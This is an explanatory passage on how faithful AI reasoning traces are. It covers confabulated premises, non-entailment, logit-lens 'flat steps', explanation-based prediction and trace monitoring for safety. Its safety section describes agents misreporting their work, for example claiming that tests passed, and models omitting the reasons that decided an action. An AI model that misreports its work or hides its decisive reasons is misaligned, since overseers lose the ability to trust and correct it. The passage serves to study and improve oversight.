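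### A repair for each fault

A reader can repair a non-entailment by hiding the model's answer and working out what the stated premises support. In the limes trace, they support "plausible", which is correct. Sometimes the premises don't support any answer, as when a model has written only that James is tall and that free throws are part of basketball. The reader then needs another premise to reach an answer.

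This method doesn't expose a confabulation, because the false premises lead to the same answer again. The reader has to check each premise against a source, correct any that are false, and then draw the conclusion again. When the premise is corrected to say that James is a basketball player, the conclusion changes from "implausible" to "plausible".

When a trace has both faults, the order in which a reader checks them matters. In one of the earlier examples, a model writes that James plays soccer but still gives the correct answer, "plausible". A reader who reworks the answer before checking that claim will get "implausible" and replace the correct answer with a wrong one.

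Testing whether fact-checking can repair a model's answers is easiest when a program can do the checking exactly. This was possible on Ye and Durrett's artificial passages, where fact-checking made InstructGPT's answers more accurate.

The closest test for bad inferences is an experiment in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026). The researchers took one model's reasoning, had another model delete any statement of the final answer, and gave the rest to several models. On clinical calculations from patients' notes, the models agreed on 25% of answers without the shared reasoning and up to 66% with it. Some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers.

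A second opinion based on the same trace is therefore not independent, and a bad trace can lower a stronger model's accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B answered 45% of the clinical questions correctly with no written reasoning, but only 24% when it received reasoning from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Pal and colleagues studied whether explanations carry over between models, not whether an answer follows from its premises. Their models also saw the patient's notes, so a model could have corrected a mistake in the reasoning without mentioning it. A stricter test would give the second model only the stated premises and the question they are supposed to settle.

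Asking a model to check its own work takes less effort but doesn't specifically target either fault. Li and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to verify each step and tried it on 40 questions from each of several tests. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0% to 40% on graduate-level science questions but fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on logic problems. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The starting score of zero therefore suggests that many first attempts contained no readable answer, and that better reasoning explains only part of the gain.

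### When the answer is right

A reader who knows that an answer is right can reasonably skip checking the trace if only the answer matters, but not if they want to learn from the reasoning or reuse it. Nwadike and colleagues mention debugging, education and agents that use software tools as cases where one wrong step can cause trouble later, even when the answer is correct.

A model can give a right answer with a bad argument when the argument's errors cancel out. Lee and Hockenmaier describe another cause, shortcut reasoning, in which the model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes an invalid argument alongside it.

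A right answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning on harder problems, because more of the traces are faulty. Suppose that half of all faulty traces reach the right answer, roughly the rate in Pham and colleagues' human-labelled set, and that all faultless traces reach it. If 20 of 100 traces are faulty, 90 answers are right, and 10 of those (11%) have faulty traces. If 80 are faulty, 60 answers are right, and 40 of those (67%) have faulty traces.

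This would help explain why invalid traces were so common among correct answers to ProcessBench's olympiad problems in 2024, although stronger models should make fewer errors on the same problems. It also fits the grade-school experiment, where invalid traces became more common as problems grew longer.

### When the trace passes both checks

A sound trace may still not describe how the model reached its answer. Li and colleagues looked for such mismatches in nine open-weight models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. They did this in three stages:

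1. At the end of each step, they used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into a probability for each possible next token, and recorded the probability of the correct answer.
2. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if this probability was above 0.3.
3. They compared this with whether the text had mentioned the correct answer yet.

On average, the internal measure and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. The most common type of mismatch, making up 58.0% of those detected, was a step that changed the probability by less than 0.02. Li and colleagues call these "confabulated steps", but "flat steps" is a clearer name.

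Many flat steps seem to have been unnecessary. When the researchers replaced the text of these steps, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. When they cut traces off at a flat step, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they did so at a random step.

Most of the flat steps (85.4%) came from traces without early commitment, meaning the model had not settled on its answer at least two steps before the text gave it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that flat steps are not just a by-product of a model settling on its answer early and continuing to write.

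Their definitions allow another explanation. A mismatch also occurs when the text has mentioned the correct answer but that answer's probability is still below 0.3. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the text tended to give the answer before the measure registered any commitment, and 99.4% of the flat steps came from traces without early commitment. The model may still have been unsure during some of those steps, rather than already decided. The measure also follows only the correct answer, so a step that moved the model from one wrong answer to another would look flat. The experiments that replaced or cut text are better evidence that a reader can't assume every step mattered.

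### Can a trace predict what the model will do next?

A model could decide on its answer before it writes anything and still report its reasons accurately. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested models' stated reasons by checking whether they help an observer predict the model's other answers. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model sees the decision and guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, who might differ only in age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

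The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Reasoning traces gave similar results to explanations written for users. A predictor could have learned something general about heart disease from any explanation, so the researchers also tried explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how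 it decides.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A reader who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

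These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who measured when an answer forms rather than which considerations determine it. But these results are limited because the questions were yes-or-no decisions, mostly about short profiles of people, and the observers were language models.

A false premise can be useful for prediction, though Mayne and colleagues didn't sort the explanations by truth or validity. Suppose a model writes that nobody under 50 gets heart disease. This is false, and a patient should not rely on it. But if the model really applies the rule, a researcher can use it to predict what the model will say about the next 45-year-old patient. A non-entailment is less useful for prediction, because a reader can't predict even the model's current answer from the reasons it states.

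### Reading traces for safety

Developers who read traces for safety want to know why a model acted as it did. A non-entailment should prompt them to investigate, because something other than the stated reasons probably determined the action. A confabulation is easier to miss. Suppose a coding agent writes that all the tests passed, so it will submit its work. The inference is reasonable, but only the test log shows whether the tests passed. Nwadike and colleagues note that researchers can replay an agent's tool calls to compare what it claimed with what it did. Developers can therefore often check claims about a model's own actions better than readers can check claims about the outside world.

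Omissions are a more serious problem. If a model leaves out the reason that decided its action, the remaining text can be true and valid, and neither people nor language models are good at noticing what is missing. Park and colleagues suggest that disagreement between a user and a model could prompt a closer audit of the reasoning. But in their study, people who agreed with a verdict were already less likely to report an error, so these audits would skip the traces that readers examine least. Auditing a random sample of traces whose conclusions the user agrees with would help find the errors these audits miss.

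A monitor that works on one model may also miss what goes wrong in another. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. Flat steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of detected mismatches, while strong disagreements between the internal measure and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Three language models that judged traces mainly from their text matched the activation-based label only 24% of the time, partly because they labelled whole traces while the activation method labelled steps. Developers should retest a monitor whenever they change how they train a model, and where possible compare its results with evidence from outside the trace.

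### What to check next

| Trace | What a reader may infer | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, with unchecked facts | The argument has no obvious gap, but its premises may be false. | Check the premises that the answer depends on against a source. |
| Non-entailment | The stated reasons don't support the answer, and something else probably produced it. The answer may still be right. | Hide the answer and work out what the premises support. |
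| Confabulation | The argument no longer supports the answer, though the answer may be right. The false premise may or may not have caused it. | Correct the premise and draw the conclusion again. To learn about the model, ask it about the same fact in a different question. |
| Mixed failure | The trace supports neither the answer nor a clear account of how the model reached it. | Correct the facts first, then work out the answer again. |
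| Sound | The answer is true if the premises strictly entail it, and probably true if it follows in the everyday sense. The model may have reached it another way. | Change a step that should matter, or ask a similar question, and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. |
| Right answer, unread trace | The reasoning may be faulty, especially if the problem is hard. | Check the premises and the inference before reusing the method. |
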